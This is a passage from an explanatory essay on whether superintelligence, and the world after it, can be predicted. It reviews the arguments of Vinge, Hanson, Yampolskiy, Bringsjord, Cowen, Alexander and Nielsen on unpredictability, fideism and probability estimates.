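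Bostrom also expected that if many independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, an agent that regularly paid more for energy than the energy was worth to it would lose resources to its rivals. But he suspected that there might not be many competing agents.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was to predict the outcome from the values of the people who create the superintelligence. A very powerful agent would reshape the world to suit its values, and its creators could influence those values. He therefore thought that forecasters might be able to list the values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, each of which would correspond to a state the world could settle into. He acknowledged that a serious mistake could give the machine values that nobody intended. This is a large exception, since nobody yet knows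 how to guarantee that an advanced AI will have the values its developers want.

Even a correct prediction of this kind could leave people ignorant of a great deal. Bostrom pointed out that even if we knew a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, we might be unable to calculate what physical arrangement would achieve this, or to imagine what the pleasure would feel like. The philosopher David Roden (2011) explores a related possibility, which he calls the disconnection thesis. Humans might be unable to understand the lives of our technological descendants, or to compare the value of those lives with their own, perhaps because the descendants' experiences would be so different. But people often predict behaviour without sharing the experience behind it. A zookeeper can predict when the bats will leave their roost without knowing what echolocation feels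 like.

The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unknowable" meant. He considered a prediction useful if it gives some futures a higher probability than others, as forecasts did before the 1996 American presidential election, when Bill Clinton was the clear favourite but not certain to win. By this standard, people can learn about the distant future by ruling things out. In 1982, for example, two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. If those facts are right, the limit also applies to a superintelligence.

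### Goldfish, ants and children

Vinge argued largely by analogy with animals. In his view, we have little hope of understanding superhuman minds if we are to them as goldfish are to us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can and so could understand higher minds at least in a general way. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), he wrote that if superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing" of psychology, neuroscience and the other sciences of mind.

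Another participant on the mailing list compared people who speculate about superhuman minds to children trying to understand adults, and concluded that such people could say nothing meaningful. In *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives*, Hanson (1998) drew the opposite conclusion, because nearly all children do come to understand the adult world. But they do so partly by growing adult brains, so the comparison supports the idea that people could understand superhuman minds by becoming more like them, and gives less support to the idea that they could do it as they are now. Vinge (1998) made a similar point in a message headed *Singularity*, agreeing that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, and might adapt to the change easily.

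The animal analogies also show less than Vinge needed. A dog will never understand mortgages, but it can predict that its owner will come home in the evening and fill its bowl.

### What Vinge conceded

Anders Sandberg, another contributor, complained that the claim of unpredictability ends "all further inquiry", much as attributing something to the will of God does among believers. Hanson, whom Vinge quotes in his reply, repeated this remark and added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked people who tried to analyse the world after superintelligence. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

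Vinge did not do so, but he conceded a good deal. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild version "still very credible". He still favoured the strong version intuitively, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson.

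Vinge had also come to think it plausible that superhuman minds would be more ordinary. People are aware of only a small part of what their brains do, and depend on the rest for abilities such as creativity. A superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported by an enormously more capable unconscious. To an outsider it would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and Vinge thought people could imagine such a mind fairly well.

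He answered the complaint about inquiry by saying that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if the transition were slow, doing so would be "a matter of life and death". This effectively concedes Bostrom's practical point, since speculation could save lives only if some of it were accurate enough to act on.

Hanson was mostly satisfied, and wrote in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and that the real disagreement was about speed. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would agree that they can't easily picture what their descendants might become after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change would probably take a few years, and Hanson thought Vinge had not justified it. For example, if faster processors meant faster progress, economic growth should have followed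 the speed of the minds doing the work. Yet growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and the huge gains in computer speed during the twentieth century had not raised growth much.

### A proof of unpredictability

Yampolskiy tried to establish by logic what Vinge had supported with analogies, and gave a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know the goals.

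1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows at most that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone who could foresee every move of a chess champion could play as well as the champion by making those moves. But foreseeing one move proves very little about a person's skill. When a champion is in check and has only one legal reply, even a beginner can predict it with certainty. Somebody might even predict 95 of a champion's next 100 moves and still lose every game because of the other five.

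The proof also needs a restriction on how people make their predictions. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could technically predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, by working through its calculations on paper. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Running a copy of a program on a second computer is a more practical way to predict it, and also requires no great intelligence. The article already rules this out by limiting its version of the principle to predictions made without a machine.

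It also limits the principle to activities too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, any careful player can force a draw, even against a superintelligence.

With these restrictions, the principle is sound but modest. An unaided person cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent agent in a complicated setting in time to use the predictions. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. He also cites the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied simple grid-based programs whose details nobody can predict without running them step by step. They found that a simpler model can sometimes reproduce such a program's large-scale behaviour while ignoring the details.

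Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they could make sure it never moved a rook diagonally. Nobody knows how to write comparable rules for a superintelligence acting in the real world. Perhaps nobody ever will, but the inability to predict its individual decisions does not prove that such rules are impossible.

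### Knowing who will win

A weak player facing Deep Blue can be nearly certain of losing yet have almost no idea how it will happen. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty". As people become more convinced that an agent is more capable than they are, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome, provided they know its goal.

Deep Blue's moves can be far more surprising than the result of the game. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. On one such measure, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of surprise. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the weak player thinks them all equally likely. Any move it makes then carries about 4.3 bits. If the player was 99 per cent sure of losing, the loss carries only about 0.014 bits, roughly 300 times less. As a rule of thumb, Yampolskiy proposes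 that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That may be right about the moves, but a wider gap makes the result less surprising.

This can seem paradoxical, since a game is just a series of moves. Arbital resolves the paradox with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of its moves, you write down the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move in that position, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to the next move of either opponent, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

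You should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move from the two opponents. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder. So your belief that Deep Blue is a strong player trying to win contains information that your move probabilities leave out. People need this belief because they can't calculate where every line of play leads, as someone with unlimited computing power could.

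People can sometimes reason this way even without knowing an agent's goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that its builders wanted to move electrical power efficiently, though they might never learn what the power was for.

Prediction is easier in chess than in the real world. The rules of chess are fixed and known, whereas a superintelligence might use facts about nature or human psychology that nobody has discovered. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, even though their brains were much the same as ours. This is a good reason to expect surprises about a superintelligence's methods, and some about what is possible at all.

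Knowing who will win also tells us less outside chess. A chess player's goal is always checkmate, but a world in which a superintelligence achieves its goals could be almost anything, depending on the goals. So the chess example shows that we can know something about more intelligent agents, but it leaves open most of what the world would be like after superintelligence.

### How ignorance could spread to the arrival question

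Knowing nothing about the world after superintelligence would not by itself stop us from settling whether superintelligence will arrive, because its arrival depends mostly on the work of humans and of machines no more intelligent than humans. In Chalmers's version of Good's argument, however, people build AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and AI+ then builds the far more intelligent AI++. If only AI++ counts as superintelligence, its arrival depends on what AI+ does. That could make the question harder to settle, because Vinge's Principle implies that we can't predict all the designs AI+ would try.

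A forecaster could predict whether AI+ would build a successor without predicting the design, just as a weak player could predict that Deep Blue would win without predicting its moves. It would matter more whether AI+ would want to build one and whether that was possible. Even a beginner who knows the rules can see that a champion with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone. Likewise, if each gain in intelligence were much harder to achieve than the last, AI+ might never reach AI++, and people could look for evidence of this long before anyone built AI+.

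## The view that belief in the singularity rests on faith

If known science leaves open whether superintelligence will arrive, people who feel sure that it will may be relying on something other than evidence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that these people are relying on faith. Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without strong enough support from reason or evidence.

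The three wrote that their conclusion "in no way implies" that the singularity will not happen. A belief held without good reason can still be true, as when a gambler is certain for no good reason that a horse will win and it does.

### A comparison with miracles

Bringsjord and his co-authors consider events with three properties. An event is weighty if rational people would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning of it, unseen if it involves beings that nobody can yet observe, and temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their main examples are the miracles of the Christian creeds, such as the resurrection of Jesus. They think the singularity, which they take to be the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people, also has all three properties. They say we can ask what belief in the miracles or in the singularity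 is based on, though they do not claim that the singularity is supernatural.

On this view, a person can believe in a being or event in three ways. A rationalist relies on a deductive argument, whose premises are at least probable and whose conclusion must be true if they are. An empiricist relies on direct perception of the being or event, perhaps with some deduction added. A fideist believes without either basis.

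Nobody can perceive an event that has not happened, so a prediction needs a rationalist basis, but past experience can supply the premises. For example, influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Someone who thinks it probable that they will keep occurring at least once every fifty years can validly deduce that another will come within a century, perhaps from a strain that does not exist yet.

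### The scale of strength

The three authors use a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm to specify how good the premises must be. It runs from "certainly false" to "certain", with "counterbalanced" in the middle and four points above it.

| Level | Example or standard |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | There is a computer screen in front of you |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Strong enough to convict someone of murder in the United States |
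| Probable | More likely than not, but too weak for a conviction |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would bet neither for nor against it |

Strong rationalism requires premises that are certain, moderate rationalism requires evident ones, and weak rationalism accepts probable ones. Bringsjord and his co-authors favour the strong version for important, unseen events that are distant in time. That standard is far too strict for predictions, because it would rule out believing that there will be another influenza pandemic. Their case therefore depends on whether belief in the singularity also fails the weak version.

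They add the rule that an argument is only as strong as its weakest inference, and they apply it to premises too, so a single counterbalanced premise is enough to make a belief fideistic.

This rule is too generous to arguments with several uncertain premises. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 70 per cent chance of arriving, and AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, a 70 per cent chance of following it. They then give the far more intelligent AI++ a 60 per cent chance of following AI+. Each of Chalmers's three premises is probable, so his conclusion counts as probable under the rule. But the chance of reaching AI++ by these steps is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent.

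The rule can also be too harsh on a belief supported by several independent arguments. If brain emulation and machine learning each had a 40 per cent chance of producing human-level AI, neither would be likely to succeed on its own. But if the two were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 per cent.

### How Chalmers's premises fare

Bringsjord and his co-authors work down the scale of certainty, concentrating on the premise that there will be human-level AI. Their supposition that human minds are more powerful than any ordinary computer is consistent, which shows that the premise is not certain. They think it also stops the premise from being beyond reasonable doubt, but that takes more than consistency, since a jury would not acquit merely because the accused might have a secret identical twin.

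They also did not find the premise evident, since they could perceive nothing in 2012 to suggest that human-level AI was coming. A sharp toddler, they wrote, "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use natural language. They added that no machine could write a program to compute a function from its mathematical definition, even for the simple functions used in introductory programming classes.

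The paper argues that the premises are not probable, because AI research in a broad sense began with Aristotle's logic more than two thousand years ago, and very fast hardware still could not match a mediocre novice programmer. The paper concedes that this "isn't much of an argument". It is weak partly because nobody had a programmable electronic computer for nearly all of that time.

They also say little about Chalmers's reasons for his premises. These reasons include the arguments from emulation, evolution and extendible methods, as well as the assumption, behind the third premise, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Awret (2012) sets out this assumption in his *Introduction* to a journal issue on Chalmers's article.

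Other contributors to the debate attacked these reasons. Awret reports that Drew McDermott argued that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are not extendible, and that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. If Aleksander is right, the third premise could be false even if the first two are true. Objections like these give a reason to think a premise improbable, whereas Bringsjord and his co-authors mostly report that they see no reason to think the premises probable, and leave the arguments from emulation and evolution unanswered.

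The claim they attack also differs from Chalmers's. It concerns superintelligence within a century, whereas he allows centuries and assumes that no defeaters intervene. His conclusion could therefore be probable even if the other claim is not.

### What would make a machine superhuman

The chapter contains a more principled argument, which goes as follows.

1. People who defend Chalmers's argument claim to know that machines more intelligent than humans will probably arrive.
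2. To know this, they must know what the difference in intelligence would consist in.
3. Nobody who expects the singularity has explained the difference.
4. So these people do not know that such machines will probably arrive.

Bringsjord and his co-authors would accept only an explanation of ultraintelligence in terms of which functions each kind of mind can compute. Playing better chess would not count. An algorithm for perfect chess already exists, and they would not be impressed by aliens whose faster hardware let them run it. They expected computers to coordinate every car on the planet one day, but they would not call those computers ultraintelligent either.

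The second step is doubtful. People knew that boiling water was hotter than ice long before physicists worked out what temperature is, because they could compare the two by touch and later with thermometers. Similarly, if a machine solved problems that no human had been able to solve, someone could have good evidence that it was more intelligent than any human without a theory of what that greater intelligence is.

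Bringsjord argued from computational power again in a companion paper, *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). As Chalmers summarises it, the main argument is that ordinary computers can never create a machine more powerful than a Turing machine, so a process that begins with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. This argument goes further than the chapter because it implies that at least one of Chalmers's premises is false.

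Chalmers's best objection is that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice, apes, average people and Einstein belong to the same class, despite the enormous differences between them. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of this class. The same objection answers the demand in the chapter for new computable functions, because explaining how Einstein differed from a mouse does not require one.

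Chalmers adds that the theorem about what computers can create applies only when the machine uses nothing but its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an ordinary AI with laboratory equipment might be able to find them and use them to build a more powerful device.

### Vinge's reply

In a short response in the same book, Vinge said he was not surprised that pure rationalism was "useless for discussing the possibility of the Singularity", because he thought it had little use outside mathematics. In his view, scientists do better by combining reasoning with experiments that disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. But he admitted that people can rarely run such experiments on future technology. He recommended that planners instead consider a variety of scenarios and watch for risks, symptoms and benchmarks that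 would show which scenario was coming true.

A planner who works this way doesn't need to believe any of the scenarios. People in a coastal town can plan for a flood and watch the river gauges even if they think a flood this year is unlikely. A planner who uses Vinge's method therefore avoids the charge of fideism, but does so by giving up the confident belief that Bringsjord and his co-authors were attacking.

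Vinge also answered their complaint that nobody had said what superhuman intelligence would be. He agreed that the software of 2012 would not become superhuman by running very fast. But he asked readers to imagine a machine that could pass Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a computer and cannot tell it from a person, and then to imagine running it much faster. He considered this "weak superhumanity" as specific a goal as the test itself. A machine that matched a good mathematician but ran a thousand times faster would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks. Given enough time, the mathematician could compute every function the machine could, but most people would still say that something important had changed.

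Vinge accepted that some people working towards the singularity might be "somewhat fideistic", and thought this was fine, because entrepreneurs with no faith would have fewer failures but would also lose or postpone many wonderful innovations. Entrepreneurs may rely on faith, but they don't need it to justify taking a risk. An investor can sensibly back a venture that has a one in ten chance of returning a hundred times the investment, even while expecting it to fail.

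### Faith or error

Many people who expect the singularity would reject the label "fideist". Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in a 2011 abstract with the same title as the chapter, described fideism as the view that one ought to believe such things despite having no evidence, or even because there is hard evidence against them. A commenter in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied to the abstract that most believers think they need evidence and think they have it. Being wrong about the evidence would not make them fideists.

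The reply is correct if "fideism" has its usual meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* describes a school of thought on which faith is independent of reason, or even hostile to it. An engineer who trusts a bridge because of a mistaken calculation has made an error of reasoning, and nobody would call that faith. The three authors reach their conclusion by ruling out rationalism and empiricism, which leaves out people who try to follow reason and do it badly. Their argument is stronger if "fideism" covers any belief without strong enough support, but then they are only claiming that the arguments for the singularity are weak.

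The belief may still have religious origins. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci attributes the belief that computers will soon become transcendently intelligent to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world. That might explain why the idea is popular, but we can learn little from it about whether the idea is true. Johannes Kepler was right that the planets go round the sun, though he favoured a sun-centred system partly because he saw in it an image of the Holy Trinity.

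### What people can see in 2026

Machines now pass both of the chapter's tests. Chatbots hold long conversations in many languages, which no toddler can do, though toddlers learn to talk from far less language than chatbots need. AI models also write working programs from mathematical definitions, including many much harder than anything in an introductory class. No machine can do this for every function that a mathematician can define, because some functions are uncomputable, meaning that no program computes them. Human programmers cannot write programs for these functions either, so requiring a machine to do so is not a fair test of human-level ability.

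In their abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that machines' failure at language counted against the singularity. If so, success at language must count in its favour. Failing a test is evidence against a theory only if success would be more likely were the theory true, so anyone who loses confidence in the theory when the test fails must gain confidence when it succeeds.

Superintelligence is still unseen, because no machine yet far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. But the premise that there will be human-level AI no longer depends on something unseen, because people can watch machines do much of what it predicts. It would be hard to argue today that this premise is no better than counterbalanced. The weakest part of Chalmers's argument is now more likely to be a later step, such as the assumption about proportionate gains that Aleksander disputed.

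### Partial belief and confident disbelief

The charge of fideism applies to people who believe that superintelligence will arrive. Someone who gives it a 30 per cent chance does not believe this, and rates it below counterbalanced on Chisholm's scale. They may have reached the figure by multiplying the probabilities of Chalmers's three premises, as in the calculation above. They still need a reason to choose 30 per cent over 3 per cent, and may only be able to defend a range. But an argument that the premises are unproven, or even that the conclusion is improbable, gives them no reason to change their estimate.

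A modest credence can also justify much of the behaviour that looks like faith. Bringsjord and his co-authors mention that people who expect the singularity think about how to prepare for it, and they give Chalmers as a level-headed example. Chalmers replies to other critics that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century would make it worth having at least a hundred people think hard about it. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, though very few believe their house will burn down.

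Confident disbelief in the singularity also needs support. The claim that superintelligence will never arrive does not exactly fit the chapter's definition, since it involves no unseen beings, but the arguments for it can be rated on the same scale. Someone who is certain that machines will fall short because human minds exceed any computer relies on a premise that is counterbalanced at best. By the weakest-link rule, that person is as much a fideist as anyone who expects the singularity.

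Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue instead, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can perfectly model the complex system of the human brain and mind. The computer scientist William Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model may not be necessary. His second objection is stronger, since aeroplanes fly without being perfect models of birds.

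Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that thought is not computable. No such argument has won general acceptance, so he sees no logical reason to think that AI will never match human intelligence. His argument counts against being certain that AI will fall short, but it is not evidence that AI will succeed.

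People can often dismiss a claim about the future without proof that it is false. As an example of a future event, Bringsjord and his co-authors mention the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians. In 2012 it was reasonable to be confident that this would not happen, because nobody had seen any sign of such aliens and very few detailed stories about the future come true. The presumption against superintelligence is much weaker, because many people are trying to build it and their machines keep improving.

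## Declining to forecast, or giving a probability

Someone who cannot prove that superintelligence will arrive, but sees no good reason to dismiss it, can either give a probability or decline to forecast. Much of the debate between these two groups concerns existential risk from AI, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably permanent. That risk is mostly about what would happen after superintelligence arrives, but estimates of it also limit what one can say about arrival. Anyone who gives a 33 per cent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone must give at least a 33 per cent chance that it will arrive.

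### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen explained why he declines to forecast. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would change. It helped produce the scientific and industrial revolutions, and later it spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. People at the start of the fossil fuel era foresaw its effects no better. Cowen thinks we can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term ones. He thinks the same is true of AI and recommends "radical agnosticism", according to which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

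Cowen also distrusts long arguments about the dangers of AI. In his view, destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is short and easy to tell, while nobody can describe in detail how a good future would work. People who keep arguing therefore become more pessimistic and talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". He may be right about this bias. In 1950, people could picture a nuclear war between the superpowers much more easily than the decades without one that followed. But a disaster that is easy to picture can also be likely, as a general European war was in July 1914.

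Cowen expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground. Most living Americans had known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he thought the slow change was ending and the dominance might be too. People would face radical uncertainty anyway, so they might as well get something in return. This is a reason not to hope for a standstill, but people who can't avoid change can still choose between kinds of change. Cowen himself favours work on making AI safer and has funded some of it.

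He is not strictly agnostic. He expects the benefits of this upheaval to considerably outweigh the harms, which is a forecast about at least the medium term. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg remarked that it is also a bold prediction to say AI will overturn most people's lives and be as unpredictable in its effects as fire.

In all of Cowen's examples, people failed to foresee the consequences of something that already existed, such as printing presses or coal mines. A person could accept everything he says about them and still forecast when engineers will build a superintelligence. Cowen himself is willing to forecast the pace of AI. In a February 2026 column, he told readers who thought AI had been advancing fast to watch what would happen as AIs started building their own code.

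Since 2023, Tyler Cowen has put more weight on the burden of proof. In the 2025 year-end episode of his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, he said that people who worry more than he does about AI should publish in peer-reviewed journals, as climate scientists do. He added that neither market prices nor most superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, support them. But if nobody is good at predicting the long-term effects of radical technologies, that includes investors and superforecasters, so their lack of alarm is only weak evidence against the worry.

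Market prices may also fail to distinguish between the two sides. Cowen has challenged the worriers to make predictions that people can invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off well. An investor who expects superintelligence has a reason to buy those shares now whether or not it will end in disaster. Share prices can therefore provide some evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive, but much less about what will happen afterward.

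### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. The charge is not entirely fair to Cowen, whose case for going ahead also relies on the claim that nobody can stand still. But Cowen did call existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", and uncertainty alone does not justify that description.

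Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and this uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone. He then considers three ways to argue from uncertainty to a low probability.

One way to give a probability is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a probability near zero. But Alexander also counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a probability near 100 per cent. His prehistory is loose, since no early human species built its successor and some lived alongside their successors for a long time. But his point still holds, because the answer depends on which base rate is used,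 and Cowen gives no argument for choosing one over the other.

The base rate for whether superintelligence will arrive varies just as much with the comparison we choose. We could compare superintelligence with powered flight, which inventors achieved after a century of failures, or with the elixir of life, which alchemists sought for much longer and never found. There is some reason to prefer the comparison with flight, because birds showed that flight was possible and brains show that intelligence is, whereas we know of no immortal person. That reason is weaker for intelligence far above the human level, because we have no example of it.

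Another way to reach a low probability is to count scenarios, but this works only if the scenarios are equally likely, and there is no reason to think they are. Suppose an alien ship is approaching Earth, and extinction is one of a hundred outcomes we can imagine. Counting would put its chance at 1 per cent. Anyone who thought of another hundred outcomes, in which the aliens study us, convert us or trade with us, could halve that estimate without changing anything about the ship.

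By the same reasoning, superintelligence could be likely even if, as Cowen claims, every specific scenario is unlikely. Each ticket in a large raffle is unlikely to win, but one of them will. "Superintelligence will exist by 2100" similarly covers a huge number of specific scenarios involving different companies, methods and dates.

Some people treat an unproven claim as if it had no chance of being true. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet done a study, so they had no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

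### Whether total ignorance means 50 per cent

Alexander proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should by default give it a probability of 50 per cent, and that anyone who prefers another number needs a specific argument. This is a case of the principle of indifference, the rule that people should treat possibilities as equally likely if they have no reason to favour any of them.

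If someone knows nothing about superintelligence and wants to know the chance that it will arrive this century, the answer depends on how they divide up the possibilities.

| How the person divides the possibilities | Chance of arrival this century |
|---|---|
| This century; not this century | 50% |
| This century; next century; later; never | 25% |
| This century by machine learning; this century by brain emulation; this century by another method; not this century | 75% |

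The same difficulty arises with quantities. Suppose all we know about a 100-kilometre drive is that it took between one and two hours. If every duration is equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that it took less than an hour and a half. But the average speed must have been between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and a drive of less than an hour and a half means a speed above about 67 kilometres an hour. If every speed is equally likely, the chance of that is about 67 per cent.

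Alexander's objection to counting scenarios therefore applies to his own rule, which counts two scenarios, the statement and its denial. He could reply that these two are special because a person who doesn't know what "greeblic" means has no more reason to affirm the statement than to deny it. That is plausible for a single nonsense statement, but the rule fails when there are several. Suppose we give 50 per cent to "bloxors are greeblic", and also to "bloxors are greeblic and frumious". We are then committed to being certain that any greeblic bloxors are frumious, even though we don't know what any of these words mean. To avoid this, we have to use the fact that the second statement claims more than the first, and then we are no longer totally ignorant.

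The rule is easier to defend as a cautious bet. If the penalty for a forecast is the square of its error, a forecast of 50 per cent always receives a penalty of 0.25, and any other forecast could receive a larger one. But this makes 50 per cent a safe answer only to a given yes-or-no question, and the person in the table would still have to decide which question to ask.

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attacked the 50 per cent rule in a 2024 podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. The rule matters less to Alexander's case than their attack suggests, because nobody is totally ignorant about AI and he does not use the rule to reach his own estimate. He wrote that he had thought about the question a lot and put the chance of extinction at 33 per cent. Pinker (2026) reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander's published figures range from one in five to one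 in three. Without the rule, Alexander can still say that a person who calls a possibility "distant" has made an estimate and must give reasons for it, just as he must.

### Nielsen's calculation

Michael Nielsen, the physicist who had questioned the word "unknowable" in the 1998 exchange about Vinge, later tried to find limits on what a sensible person could believe. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* (Nielsen, 2011) defined three events.

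- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, and soon far exceed ours.
- C: this transforms the world until it is utterly unrecognisable.

Nielsen calls C the Singularity. He assumes that C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so the chance of C is the chance that all three happen:

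P(C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|B)

P(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. To see why the numbers multiply, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures. If A happens in half of them, that leaves 500. If B happens in half of those, 250 remain, and if C happens in 55 per cent of those, about 138 are left. The probability of C is then about 14 per cent.

Nielsen gives ranges for each input instead of single values. The widest ranges cover the views of everyone he considers reasonable, from committed sceptics to committed enthusiasts, and the narrower ranges cover moderate views.

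| | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(B given A) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| P(C given B) | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| P(C) | 0.002 to 0.729 | 0.012 to 0.512 |

Multiplying the lowest values in the first column gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500, and multiplying the highest gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. A moderate person's estimate falls between roughly 1 and 50 per cent.

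Nielsen excluded more extreme inputs because they would require knowledge that nobody had. Someone who put P(A) at 0.01 would need a deep insight into how human thought works and why computers could not match it. He thought even Penrose would admit that his own argument was speculative. Someone who put P(A) at 0.99 would have to know that no unexpected obstacle lay ahead and that civilisation would not suffer a major collapse in the next hundred years, although most past civilisations lasted only a few centuries. Nielsen also warned that people tend to be overconfident, citing a 1960 experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time.

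This reasoning works for each input but gives a strange result for the product. Nielsen says that a very low probability implies a good understanding of why the event won't happen. If he had applied that test directly to C, he might have excluded anything below 0.1, but because he split C into three steps first, he accepts 0.002. The answer depends on how we divide the question, as it does with the principle of indifference. Low probabilities don't always need special insight, since a claim can also be improbable because it requires many things to happen. We know nothing about the next British prime minister's birthday, but we can give 3 March a chance of about one in 365.

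C is also partly about what happens after superintelligence arrives. Superintelligence exists once B has happened, so the first two inputs are enough to estimate the probability that it will arrive. Without the third input, that probability is 0.01 to 0.81 for the widest ranges and 0.04 to 0.64 for the moderate ones. These figures may still be too low, because people might build a superintelligence through steady improvement, without any machine rapidly improving itself.

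In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe and emphasises another way that multiplying uncertain numbers can mislead. Suppose that each of three inputs is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The eight possible products average 0.125, but seven of them are below 0.1, and most of the average comes from the one case in which all three inputs are 0.9. Bates concludes that "means are misleading" and gives 1.6 per cent as a best estimate of the catastrophe risk. Knowing that the risk is probably lower than the average is useful, but the average is still the fair price for a bet on a single outcome, just as a raffle ticket has some value even though it will probably win nothing.

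### What has changed since 2011

Nielsen's first input, P(A), has changed most. In 2011 he could imagine a reasonable sceptic putting it at 0.2. That figure would now be very hard to defend, because machines already outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks and 85 years remain in his 100-year window.

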